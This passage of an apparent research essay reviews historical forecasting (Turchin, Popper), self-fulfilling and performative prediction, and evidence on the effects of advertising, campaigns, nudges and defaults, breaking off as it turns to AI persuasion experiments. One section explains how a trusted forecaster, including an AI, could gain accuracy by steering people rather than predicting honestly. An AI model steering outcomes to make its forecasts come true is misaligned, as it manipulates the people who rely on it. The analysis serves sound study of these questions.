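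The success on the number of events is less impressive than it sounds. The threshold isn't adjusted for population, and 100 events among 340 million Americans is equivalent to about 60 in 1970. Only four of the 97 were riots. Most were what the database calls terrorism, a category that includes attacks on schools, workplaces and "society as a whole", so it covers many mass shootings with no obvious political aim. The list includes the murder of four students in a house in Idaho, and it appears to count one shooting in Jacksonville twice. Mike Alexander, a reader of the 2017 post, had estimated from a separate list of mass shootings that such attacks were already happening about 70 times every five years. A modest continuation of that trend would have reached 100 without any breakdown among the elite.

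Political violence in the United States did rise. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported in September 2025 that it was at its highest since the 1970s, with roughly 150 politically motivated attacks in half a year. Liberal Currents' *The Return of Political Violence* judged in 2026 that levels were still far below those of the country's worst eras, although the trends resembled how those eras began. Turchin was right about the direction when many people expected the opposite, but he was wrong about the deaths. His theory is mainly about organised groups, whereas individuals committed most of the violence, which he calls an interesting new observation.

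History provides more cases. Turchin and Korotayev list about 20 that researchers have studied in detail, from the fall of the Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt, but nearly all are periods when a crisis occurred. If high stress had preceded 20 crises but also occurred in 80 periods that stayed calm, a high index would mean only a 20% chance of a crisis. To find out how often crises follow high stress, researchers would have to calculate the index for calm periods as carefully as for violent ones.

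Turchin's team plans to model twelve present-day countries and publish forecasts for the coming decades. Orlandi and Turchin (2025) have already projected Japan's index to 2050 under several policies in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*, and they intend to check the projections after ten years. Twelve forecasts would be far more informative than one, especially if some are forecasts of calm.

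### When the records are missing

Historians can't go back and collect the data such tests need. Turchin and his colleagues founded the Seshat databank in 2011 to gather what exists. It turns historians' and archaeologists' knowledge of past societies into coded entries that a computer can analyse. Gaps in the record caused problems for its most prominent result.

In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and others used Seshat to test whether belief in gods who punish wrongdoing had helped large societies to form. Their paper in *Nature* covered 414 societies over 10,000 years and concluded that such gods appeared only after societies had become complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that about 61% of the entries on moralising gods had been blank, and that Whitehouse's team had treated every blank as an absence of the belief. When Beheim's group removed those absences, moralising gods tended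 to appear before the growth in complexity.

A simple example shows why the blanks mattered so much. Suppose a people worshipped a punishing god from 1000 BC, built a large state by 500 BC and started to write in 300 BC. The first evidence of the god would date from 300 BC, two centuries after the state. If researchers treat the lack of earlier records as evidence that the god wasn't yet worshipped, the state will seem to have come first. Large societies were much more likely to write, so the same error recurs around the world and adding more cases doesn't average it out.

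Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. They maintained that their conclusion held when they treated the gaps better, and later published new analyses supporting it. Beheim's group did not consider its own reversed result settled either, given the state of the data. A more capable intelligence might infer some lost beliefs from graves, temples or later texts. But where a belief left no trace, the answer will depend on what the analyst assumes.

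### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper thought nobody could predict the course of history, however good the records. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. The second premise rests on the logical point that someone who could say today exactly what a scientist will discover next year would already have made the discovery.

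Turchin replies that discoveries are less unpredictable than Popper claimed. Scientists ignored Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity in 1865, but in 1900 three scientists published the same findings within two months, which suggests that conditions by then favored the discovery. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a computer chip, has held for decades. These examples show that the timing or pace of progress can be predictable, but not that anyone could have foreseen its content. A forecaster in 1970 who knew Moore's law would still not have known about social media.

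The main reply from cliodynamics is that a forecaster needs to know only the pressures on a society, not what will trigger a crisis. Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which strain builds up slowly before a sudden slip. Nobody could have predicted that a Tunisian fruit seller would set himself on fire in 2010 and start the Arab Spring, but researchers can measure wages, debt and the number of young adults years in advance. Popper's view allows for such forecasts, because he accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under stated conditions and objected to unconditional prophecies about where history was going.

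The reply works best over a decade or two. Everyone who will be in their twenties in 2040 has already been born, and inventions are unlikely to change their number much. But inventions can affect wages, which depend on the demand for workers. Turchin estimates that demand by dividing the economy's output by each worker's productivity, which depends on technology. A forecast of political stress 50 years ahead therefore includes an implicit forecast of inventions, which Popper said nobody could make. Separating pressures from triggers also makes the theory harder to refute, since its defenders can explain any quiet decade by saying that the trigger has not yet come, unless they have set a deadline, as Turchin did in 2017.

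Popper extended his argument to machines, arguing that no predictor of any kind can work out its own future results before it reaches them. This limit applies only to the predictor's own knowledge, so an intelligence far ahead of human scientists could foresee many of their discoveries because it had already made them. It still could not foresee its own future discoveries, and once it began to act on them, they might affect history more than the human ones.

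In *How Do Societies End “End Times”?*, Turchin (2025) compares a society heading for crisis to a ball rolling down a narrow valley, which is hard to stop or deflect. At the crisis point the valley opens out and the ball may go in many directions, just as the society may end up anywhere from total collapse to a settlement without civil war. If he is right, a government could use his theory to learn decades ahead that it was in danger, but the theory would help much less in predicting how the crisis would end.

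## Predictions that change what they predict

A government that believed a forecast of crisis from Turchin's theory might raise wages or pay off debt in time to prevent the crisis, which would make the forecast wrong. This is an example of reflexivity, the property that a prediction about people can change the behaviour it predicts.

A forecast can also make itself come true. In the classic example, from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagined a sound American bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank can't pay its depositors, and so many of them rush to withdraw their money that it fails. Anyone who had predicted the failure could then cite it as proof, although the bank would have survived without the rumour. Merton points out that astronomers' predictions have no such effect on the orbit of Halley's Comet.

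Merton's main real-world example was the exclusion of Black workers from American trade unions after the First World War. White members justified it by saying that Black workers were strikebreakers. But exclusion closed many jobs to them, so thousands took work from employers whose staff were on strike. Merton's evidence that exclusion came first is that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers. He gives no figures, and American labour law also changed substantially in those years, but his explanation fits the decline in strikebreaking much better than the unionists' did.

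Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek legend, Oedipus's father abandons him because of a prophecy that the boy will kill him, so Oedipus later kills his father without recognising him. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) treats Popper's term as another name for Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, but Popper also meant it to cover predictions that make themselves false. If everyone believed that share prices would rise for three days and then fall, he wrote, people would sell on the third day and the fall would come early.

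In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 characteristics that researchers had found to predict which shares would do well. The extra returns were 26% lower than in the original data during the period between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Some of the original findings were probably flukes, which would explain a decline before publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further decline to investors who read the research and traded on it.

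### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the 1954 replies by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, by Herbert Simon. All three accepted that a public forecast can change the outcome, but they asked whether a forecaster could allow for this and publish a forecast that would still come true.

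Suppose a forecaster publishes a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and the forecast affects the result. If the forecast is 0%, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if it is 100%, the result can't be higher. If the result also changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, at least one forecast must equal the result it produces, so it would come true if published.

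For example, suppose a candidate has 52% support and some voters like to back a winner, which political scientists call a bandwagon effect. Each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% gains the candidate another 0.3 points:

f(p) = 0.52 + 0.3(p − 0.5)

A forecaster who publishes 52% will be wrong, because the candidate will then get 52.6%. Setting f(p) equal to p gives 0.7p = 0.37, so the correct forecast is 52.9%. If voters instead favour the underdog just as strongly, the 0.3 becomes −0.3, which gives 1.3p = 0.67 and a correct forecast of 51.5%.

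The forecaster has to know how people will react. If a forecaster expected a bandwagon and published 52.9%, but voters favoured the underdog, the candidate would get only 51.1%. Researchers don't agree on which reaction is more common, and *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* suggests that it may depend on the country and the kind of election. The forecaster must also know how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If half the voters in the bandwagon example ignored the forecast, the correct figure would be 52.4%. A correct forecast may therefore exist even though no one knows enough to find it.

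### When no forecast can come true

The proof fails if a small change in the forecast can make the result jump. Suppose everyone in a town goes to a bar if the forecast says that fewer than 60% will go, and stays at home otherwise. Attendance drops from 100% to zero when the forecast rises from 59% to 60%, so no forecast comes true.

The example comes from *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994), which simulated 100 people without a public forecast. Each person had several rules for guessing attendance from earlier weeks, such as "the same as last week", and followed whichever had worked best. Attendance kept changing from week to week, but its average settled at 60. A forecaster could have predicted that average, but any figure announced for next week would have been wrong if everyone believed it.

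A correct forecast can exist if people differ in how much crowding they will accept. If their limits are spread evenly between 50% and 70%, the share who go falls smoothly as the forecast rises through that range, and a forecast of 58.3% comes true. But a correct forecast can be impossible for other reasons. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

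Deliberate defiance can also create a jump. Suppose two candidates each have 45% of the vote, and the remaining 10% agree to vote together against whichever candidate the forecast puts ahead. The predicted winner will then lose by 10 points. If the forecast is a tie, the group can break the tie by voting for either candidate. A tenth of the voters, if they stay united, can therefore make a correct public forecast impossible.

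A forecaster can still be right on average by choosing forecasts at random. In the original bar example, the forecaster could announce a figure just below 60% on six nights out of ten and exactly 60% on the other four. The bar would be full on six nights and empty on four, so average attendance would match the average forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can always achieve this sort of average accuracy, however people react, if they can learn from enough rounds. But in the bar every forecast is badly wrong, and the regulars would presumably stop believing the forecasts.

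### Telling one person what they will choose

Defying a prediction is easiest for a single person. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the British physicist and brain scientist Donald MacKay starts from cases such as epileptic convulsions, where everyone agrees that the physical state of the brain determines what a person does. His best-known argument, from around 1960, supposes that brain states also determine all our choices and that a scientist can predict those choices by examining our brains.

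Suppose the scientist predicts that Ann will accept a job. Telling her changes her brain, so the prediction is now based on an outdated description of it. The scientist could allow for this change and give Ann a prediction that will be correct if she believes it. But because it depends on her belief, she would not be mistaken to disbelieve it. MacKay concluded that no prediction of her choice has an unconditional claim on her belief, even if physics determines everything she does.

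The argument works only where hearing the prediction could make a difference. If Ann will eat breakfast tomorrow whether or not she believes a prediction that she will, she would be wrong to doubt it. The argument also applies to machines. An engineer could build a lamp that stays off unless it receives the message "you will be off", which switches it on. No message sent to the lamp could then correctly state whether it was about to be on or off. An observer who kept quiet could still predict both Ann and the lamp perfectly, so MacKay's argument limits what a predictor can tell people rather than what it can know about them.

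### Policies and prices

People can make a forecast fail without hearing it, because they also react to what others do with it. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about government policy in 1976. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point of inflation above that. If people have long expected 2% inflation, higher inflation will go with lower unemployment in past data. A government might conclude that 6% inflation would cut unemployment to 3%. It would at first, but once people expected 6%, unemployment would return to 5%.

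Perdomo describes the Lucas critique as an instance of the problem Morgenstern raised. More data from the years of low inflation would not have helped the government predict the outcome, because the new policy changed the pattern in the data. Lucas proposed modelling how people form expectations and make decisions, so that economists could work out how behaviour would change under a new policy. The critique is therefore a strong objection to forecasts that extend past trends, but a weaker one to forecasts based on an understanding of why people behave as they do.

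The investor George Soros applied reflexivity to financial markets in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). He argued that share prices can affect how well companies do as well as reflect it. One of his examples was the 1960s boom in American conglomerates. Suppose a company earns $100 a year, has 100 shares, and trades at $20 a share. It issues 50 new shares to buy another firm that also earns $100 but costs only $1,000. Earnings per share rise from $1 to $1.33, although neither business has improved. Investors who mistake this for growth push the share price higher, which makes the next purchase easier, until they lose confidence and the process reverses.

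This explains how a mistaken belief can sustain itself for a while, but Soros offers no reliable way to predict when it will stop. His own success is ambiguous evidence. In September 1992 his fund sold about $10 billion worth of pounds, betting that Britain would have to devalue. Britain did, but the sale added to the pressure on the currency, so he helped cause what he had predicted.

### Performative prediction

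Machine-learning researchers call predictions that affect their own outcomes performative. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded this field, gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. When a model's predictions stop matching reality, its owner usually retrains it on newer data, but the model has already influenced that data. The paper calls a model stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. A stable model is like a public forecast that comes true, except that it makes a separate prediction for each person.

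They proved that, if the measure of error is suitably well behaved, repeated retraining leads to a stable model whenever

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, β is how strongly a shift in the data affects the correction that retraining makes, and γ is how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from the best fit. So retraining works if people react weakly enough to the model, compared with how strongly the data favour a single best fit.

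In the bandwagon example, with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.3, so the condition holds. If the same election could be repeated, a pollster who started with a forecast of 52% and then always published the previous result would see results of 52.6%, then 52.8%, and soon 52.9%. In the bar where people differ in how much crowding they accept, ε is 5 and the condition fails. A forecast of 58% brings in 60% of the town, a forecast of 60% brings in 50%, and a forecast of 50% brings in everybody. A correct forecast exists, but repeatedly publishing the previous result moves the forecast away from it.

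*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that if results depend linearly on forecasts, two rounds are enough to work out how strongly a forecast affects the result. In the repeated election, the first result is 0.6 points higher than the first forecast, and the second result is 0.18 points higher than the first. The ratio of the second rise to the first, 0.3, is the strength of the bandwagon effect, and the correct forecast can be calculated from it. Nobody can repeat a real election like this, but a traffic service can try something similar every morning.

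Hardt also considers much stronger reactions. Suppose a website promotes videos according to how long it expects people to watch them, and each extra minute it predicts leads people to watch two minutes more. Ordinary retraining then produces ever larger predictions. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can prevent this. With a suitable penalty, the predictions settle at a fifth of the true viewing times but still rank the videos by their underlying appeal. The ranking may be wrong if promotion helps some videos more than others, but the result is still good evidence that a predictor can learn what people like even when its predictions strongly affect what they watch.

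### The power of a trusted forecaster

Predictions that affect outcomes can be made accurate in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means finding patterns in how people already behave, and steering means pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

Forecasters can have a large incentive to steer events. In an example from Perdomo, the chance of an event is one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast, except that a forecast of exactly 50% makes the chance 51%. A forecaster who tries to match the true chance will forecast about 50% and get a Brier score of about 0.25, no better than someone who knows nothing. A forecaster who always says 0% makes the event happen only 1% of the time and scores 0.01. Honest forecasts are guaranteed the best Brier score only if the forecast doesn't affect the event.

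Developers could remove an AI forecaster's incentive to make the world more predictable. *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* discusses a training method that adjusts the forecaster as if its forecasts had no effect on the world. This leads it towards forecasts that come true once published. But when several different forecasts would each come true if published, something still has to determine which one it makes.

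Merton's bank is such a case. If depositors completely trust a forecaster, the bank will survive if the forecaster says it will and fail if the forecaster says it will, so the forecaster is choosing the outcome. A numerical forecast can also have more than one value that would come true. Suppose 30% of people will adopt a new payment app if the forecast is 40% or less, and 70% will if it is 60% or more. Between 40% and 60%, each extra percentage point in the forecast raises adoption by two points. A forecast of 30%, 50% or 70% would then come true.

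Palacio-Vera reaches a similar conclusion in a model where everyone does what they expect others to do. In this model, a fully trusted public forecaster can be right even when nobody could have made a correct private forecast. An excellent record of public predictions may therefore come from the forecaster's influence rather than foresight, and an observer who sees only the forecasts and results can't tell which.

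People's reactions limit a forecaster's power. In the bandwagon election, only one forecast comes true. A forecaster who dishonestly published 70% would raise the candidate's share to 58%, which might be enough to win a close race. But the 12-point error would be obvious, and fewer people would believe the next forecast. The reversed download counts in Music Lab also lifted weak songs only for a while. A trusted forecaster has the most power where people mainly want to do what others are doing, as in bank runs and some protests.

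### Keeping the forecast secret

A prediction that nobody hears or acts on can't change anything, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in claiming that a model's predictions about people are always performative. Reflexivity is therefore a much greater problem for a central bank or a pollster, who must publish, than for a company or an AI that predicts people without telling them.

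A prediction is harder to keep secret once the predictor acts on it. An investor who secretly expects a share to rise will push up its price by buying it, and other investors may notice. A persuader who predicts that someone will be lonely on Friday evening, and sends a message then, also changes what happens, but does so deliberately. The persuader needs to predict only how the person will respond to the message.

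### Several strong predictors

Morgenstern recognised that a single dominant forecaster has more influence than one among many. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this influence called performative power, which is the largest average change a company could cause in people's behaviour or data by changing its algorithm. In a simple model where companies offer identical services and users can switch freely, competition between two companies is enough to reduce each one's performative power to zero.

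Real services are rarely so easy to replace. In experiments cited by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, consistently moving the top search result down the page reduced its clicks by up to 66%. Combining this with assumptions about how much of a website's traffic comes from Google, they estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the visits to a rival shopping service. This power comes from controlling what people see, so a rival with equally good predictions but few users would not have it.

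Competing forecasters also have to predict one another. Suppose voters in the bandwagon election react to the average of two forecasts. If one forecaster publishes 60%, the correct figure for the other is 54.1% rather than 52.9%. In the payment-app example, a single forecaster could choose the outcome, but rival forecasts of 30% and 70% would average 50%, so half the people would adopt the app and both forecasts would be wrong.

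A shared forecast can have the opposite effect. Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* analyses a repeated game in which all players act on the same public forecast, which is accurate on average. The forecasts are often close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. A single public forecaster could therefore help rivals settle into a predictable pattern, at least if they all kept acting on its forecasts.

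Keeping a prediction secret does not help much either when the other side gains by being unpredictable. Suppose one AI hides a coin in one of two boxes and another guesses which. If the first AI picks a box at random, the second will be right only half the time, however intelligent it is. People are poor at behaving randomly, so a strong predictor might beat them easily. But they can remove that advantage by tossing a coin or letting another AI choose for them.

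## How much advertising and nudges change behaviour

An advertiser can make a profit by showing one message to millions of people even if only a few respond, so it doesn't need to predict what any particular person will do. Companies, political campaigns and governments have tested such messages in randomised experiments on people going about their ordinary lives. The average effects are mostly small, and many are hard to detect even in an experiment with a million people.

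### Looking for 35 cents

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online advertising experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. In a typical retail campaign, customers spent an average of $7 each during the test, but the standard deviation was $75, because purchases were rare and some were large. The advertising cost 14 cents a person, so a retailer that keeps half of every sale as gross profit has to raise sales by 28 cents a person to break even. An increase of 35 cents, or 5%, would earn a return of 25%.

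To detect an effect of that size, an experiment needs roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

people in each group. Here σ is the standard deviation, δ is the effect, 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With σ at $75 and δ at $0.35, n is 720,000. The two groups together therefore need 1.44 million people, which fits the view of Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2013), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, that a clean experiment typically takes over a million.

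Even that would show only that the advertising had some effect. To tell a 25% return from breaking even, the retailer would have to detect the 7-cent difference between 28 and 35 cents. Because that difference is a fifth of 35 cents, the experiment would need 25 times as many people, or 18 million in each group. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. Lewis and Rao caution that their figures may not apply to small firms or new products.

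A more intelligent advertiser would face the same noise. Whether someone buys a $500 sofa this fortnight depends much more on whether they have just moved house than on a banner advertisement. To learn which of two banners works better, an advertiser who didn't know who had moved would need to test them on about as many customers as anyone else would.

Instead of running an experiment, many companies compare people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't. This can overstate the advertisement's effect, because advertisers target likely buyers. If people who didn't see it spend $7 on average, and those who did would have spent 10% more anyway, that adds 70 cents to the difference. An advertisement that raises spending by 35 cents per person then appears to raise it by $1.05.

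In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether statistical adjustment could remove this bias. They took 663 randomised experiments on Facebook, ignored the control groups, and tried to recover the true effects from over 5,000 facts about each user. They used two methods. Matching compares users who saw the advertisement with users who did not but had a similar estimated chance of seeing it. Double machine learning predicts both who will see the advertisement and who will buy, then looks for a relationship between the errors in the two predictions.

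| Median increase in | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An advertiser can't correct for this by dividing by a fixed number. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of 15 campaigns, found that such methods usually overestimated the effect but sometimes greatly underestimated it. The 2022 paper attributes the errors to the data more than the models, because an auction determines who sees each advertisement and platforms don't usually store all the details. A platform's owner can avoid the problem by running experiments, so it can learn what influences people much more reliably than an outsider who only observes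 them.

Television advertising looks even weaker. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the advertising elasticity of 288 brands of packaged goods, which is the percentage by which a brand's sales rise when its advertising rises by 1%. The median was 0.014, so doubling a brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. Earlier reviews of published studies had reported averages above 0.15. For more than 80% of the brands, a given week's advertising cost more than it earned, with advertising in all other weeks unchanged.

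Shapiro and colleagues relied on accidents in the way stations sell airtime, which leave some cities with more advertising than others for reasons unrelated to demand, rather than on a randomised experiment. Randomised tests of 141 brands in the 1980s found an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than theirs. Most shoppers already know these brands, so an elasticity near zero is weak evidence of what a first advertisement could do for a product nobody has heard of.

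### What campaigns do to votes

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined the results of 40 field experiments on letters, calls, visits and advertisements from American campaigns.

| Type of election and timing | Average effect on vote share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 pp | −0.29 to 0.55 |
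| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 pp | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 pp | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Party primaries | 4.51 pp | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 pp | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman's best estimate is that contact in the last two months of a general election wins over one voter in 800. The interval around that estimate is narrow largely because a single study of mailings carries nearly three quarters of the statistical weight. The older studies of face-to-face contact were too imprecise to settle much, so Kalla and Broockman ran nine experiments with an organisation that sends canvassers door to door, and again found an average effect of about zero.

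The party label may explain why campaigns change few votes in general elections. By election day most voters have heard the arguments they care about, and knowing a candidate's party is enough for them to choose. Campaigns do change votes on ballot measures, which carry no party label. So the limit in general elections seems to come from the situation rather than from fixed stubbornness in voters.

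Political advertisements have little effect even when people are made to watch them. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments, with 34,000 American participants, on 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement moved the candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on voting intentions was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

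A pollster once objected that such experiments show people too little advertising to reveal its effect. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested much heavier exposure in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. For eight months before the 2020 election, a left-leaning group spent $8.9 million on social media advertisements against Donald Trump in five closely fought states. People in the treatment group received an average of 754 advertisements. Overall turnout did not change. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The researchers could not observe how anyone voted, so they could not tell whether the advertisements made people switch sides.

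Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, approached the question from the other direction. They removed all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the same election. Users in the Facebook control group saw about 23 a week. Removal had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates or turnout, and the results rule out an effect on turnout of more than about 0.7 percentage points. (The article prints this as 0.0069 percentage points, apparently a proportion with the wrong unit.)

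This was a weak test of how much advertising could influence undecided voters, because the parties mostly showed advertisements to their own supporters. Of the presidential advertisements, 46% were requests for donations and only 26% were meant to persuade.

Advertising with no detectable effect may still have been worth the money. The results rule out changes in Trump's favourability larger than 0.024 standard deviations. The retail campaign that earned a 25% return moved sales by only about a fifth of that limit, or 0.005 standard deviations (0.35/75). A Cato Institute brief on the study estimates that $1,000 of extra advertising could have gained at most 30 net votes, compared with an earlier estimate of 6 votes for television. The true number could be zero, but online advertising is cheap enough that a campaign might reasonably buy it anyway.

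*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) reports a companion experiment in which people deactivated their accounts for six weeks. This reduced political participation, mainly online, and people who left Facebook knew less about general news. Turnout and opinions of the candidates hardly changed. But six weeks is short compared with the years most of these people had used the platforms. Their friends also stayed online, so the experiment can't show what an election without Facebook would look like.

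### When a small average matters

All these experiments tested methods campaigns already use, in roughly the amounts they already buy, but some of the effects are large enough to matter in a close race. An effect of 0.13 points on a candidate's vote share changes the margin by 0.26 points, because the opponent loses what the candidate gains. Biden won Arizona in 2020 by 0.3 points. To gain 0.26 points, though, a campaign would have to reach every voter while its opponent did nothing, and the true effect might be zero. The $8.9 million campaign is a more realistic guide to scale. If its estimated effects are right, it changed whether about 3,600 people voted, among the million or so across five states who leaned most clearly to one side. Biden's lead in Arizona alone was 10,457 votes.

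An average can also hide a minority who respond strongly. Coppock and colleagues found that Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people inside and outside battleground states. This is good evidence against large differences between those groups, but the people who respond strongly might be spread across parties and states.

Campaigns have sometimes found one. The canvassing organisation that worked with Kalla and Broockman ran experiments early in the 2016 race to see who responded, then concentrated on similar people. In one state this gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, compared with targeting by polls and intuition. It worked only in some elections, and it took real experiments on real voters, because the responsive people were hard to identify in advance. (Tailoring messages to personality, discussed earlier, has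 a much patchier record.)

Hewitt (2024), a study of campaigns' own advertising experiments, found that it is hard to predict which advertisements will persuade, so campaigns gain an advantage by testing them. Most of the benefit goes to campaigns with enough money to show the winning advertisement widely. A persuader who could predict the winner would save the cost of testing, but would still be choosing among advertisements with mostly small effects.

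### Nudges and missing studies

A nudge influences what people do by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option or changing prices much. Examples include a text message reminder, a simpler form, or a letter saying that most neighbours have already paid their tax. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2021), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 400 results from about 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect that size would raise the share of people doing something from 20% to about 37%, far more than campaigns usually achieve.

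The published studies were a biased sample, however. Researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results, and in a small study only a large measured effect is significant. Suppose a nudge really raises take-up from 20% to 21.4%, and many teams each test it on 200 people, with another 200 as a control group. Chance will move each team's result by about 4 percentage points in either direction. A result has to reach nearly 8 points to count as significant, and about one team in 19 will get one that large by luck. If only those teams publish, the average published effect will be 9.5 points, while the real effect is 1.4.

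The political advertising experiments also show how reading only statistically significant results can mislead. Only four of the 59 experiments found a statistically significant effect on a candidate's rating, and in three of those four the effect was the opposite of what the ad intended. Someone who read only those four might have built a theory about when advertising backfires.

Mertens and her colleagues had noticed signs of publication bias and warned that the true effect could be much smaller. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) then reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They averaged several models of publication bias, some based on a shortage of results that narrowly miss significance and others on a tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval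 from 0.00 to 0.14. They also found that the effects of nudges varied a great deal, so some nudges could still work well even if the average is near zero.

Such corrections depend on assumptions about unpublished studies. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided this problem by obtaining the complete records of two "nudge units" that run trials for American government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a comparable set of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. Maier's corrected average, reached by a quite different method, is equivalent to 1.6 points for a behaviour that 20% of people already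 do, which is close to the nudge units' 1.4.

An effect of 1.4 points is still useful when a letter costs almost nothing. In a trial published in 2025, Angela Duckworth and colleagues sent weekly emails to 140,461 American primary-school teachers, who had millions of pupils between them, to encourage pupils' progress in an online maths course. Compared with plain reminders, the 15 kinds of email increased progress by an average of 1.9%. The best kind increased it by 5.1%, or 3.3% after the researchers adjusted for the likelihood that the top result was partly luck.

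### Changing a choice without changing a mind

Defaults, which apply when someone does nothing, are the main exception. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had started to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Although employees were free to join or leave the plan both before and after the change, 86% of those hired under the new rule were in it, compared with 49% of those hired during the year before.

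Defaults have such a large effect because, unlike most nudges, they work on people who do nothing. Suppose 30% of employees would fill in a form to get a pension, 20% would fill in a form to refuse one, and the other 50% would never get round to either. Then 30% will have a pension if they have to opt in, and 80% if they have to opt out. Switching to opt-out adds 50 percentage points without changing anyone's opinion of pensions. Under the opt-in rule, a letter that got a tenth of the 50% who do nothing to sign up would add only 5 points. Some people also take the default as advice from their employer.

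Advertising and nudges have the least influence where people care about the outcome. When a British firm set its default pension contribution at an unusually high 12% of pay, most employees had moved to another rate within a year. A default can also change people's recorded choices without changing much else. Several countries have switched to presuming that adults consent to donate their organs, but a 2024 study of five of them found no increase in donations from the dead. Doctors commonly still ask the family, who may not see not opting out as a decision to donate.

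Even pension defaults raise saving less over a working life than they first appear to. James Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed employees at nine American companies and allowed for people who changed jobs and withdrew their savings. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income.

Setting a default also requires control over the form. A campaign doesn't have this, since no ballot comes with a candidate already marked, but technology companies often do. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with Google users. When the researchers asked them to choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers changed the default to Bing, many people never changed it back, apparently because they weren't paying attention. Of the people who accepted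 payment to use Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it afterwards because it was better than they had expected.

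## How much a persuasive AI can do in conversation

A few minutes of conversation with an AI can change people's opinions much more than a political advertisement usually does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found this for seven advanced models. The most demanding test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which AI systems competed against human experts who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. British adults rated their agreement with one of ten policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

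| Persuader | Average effect on agreement |
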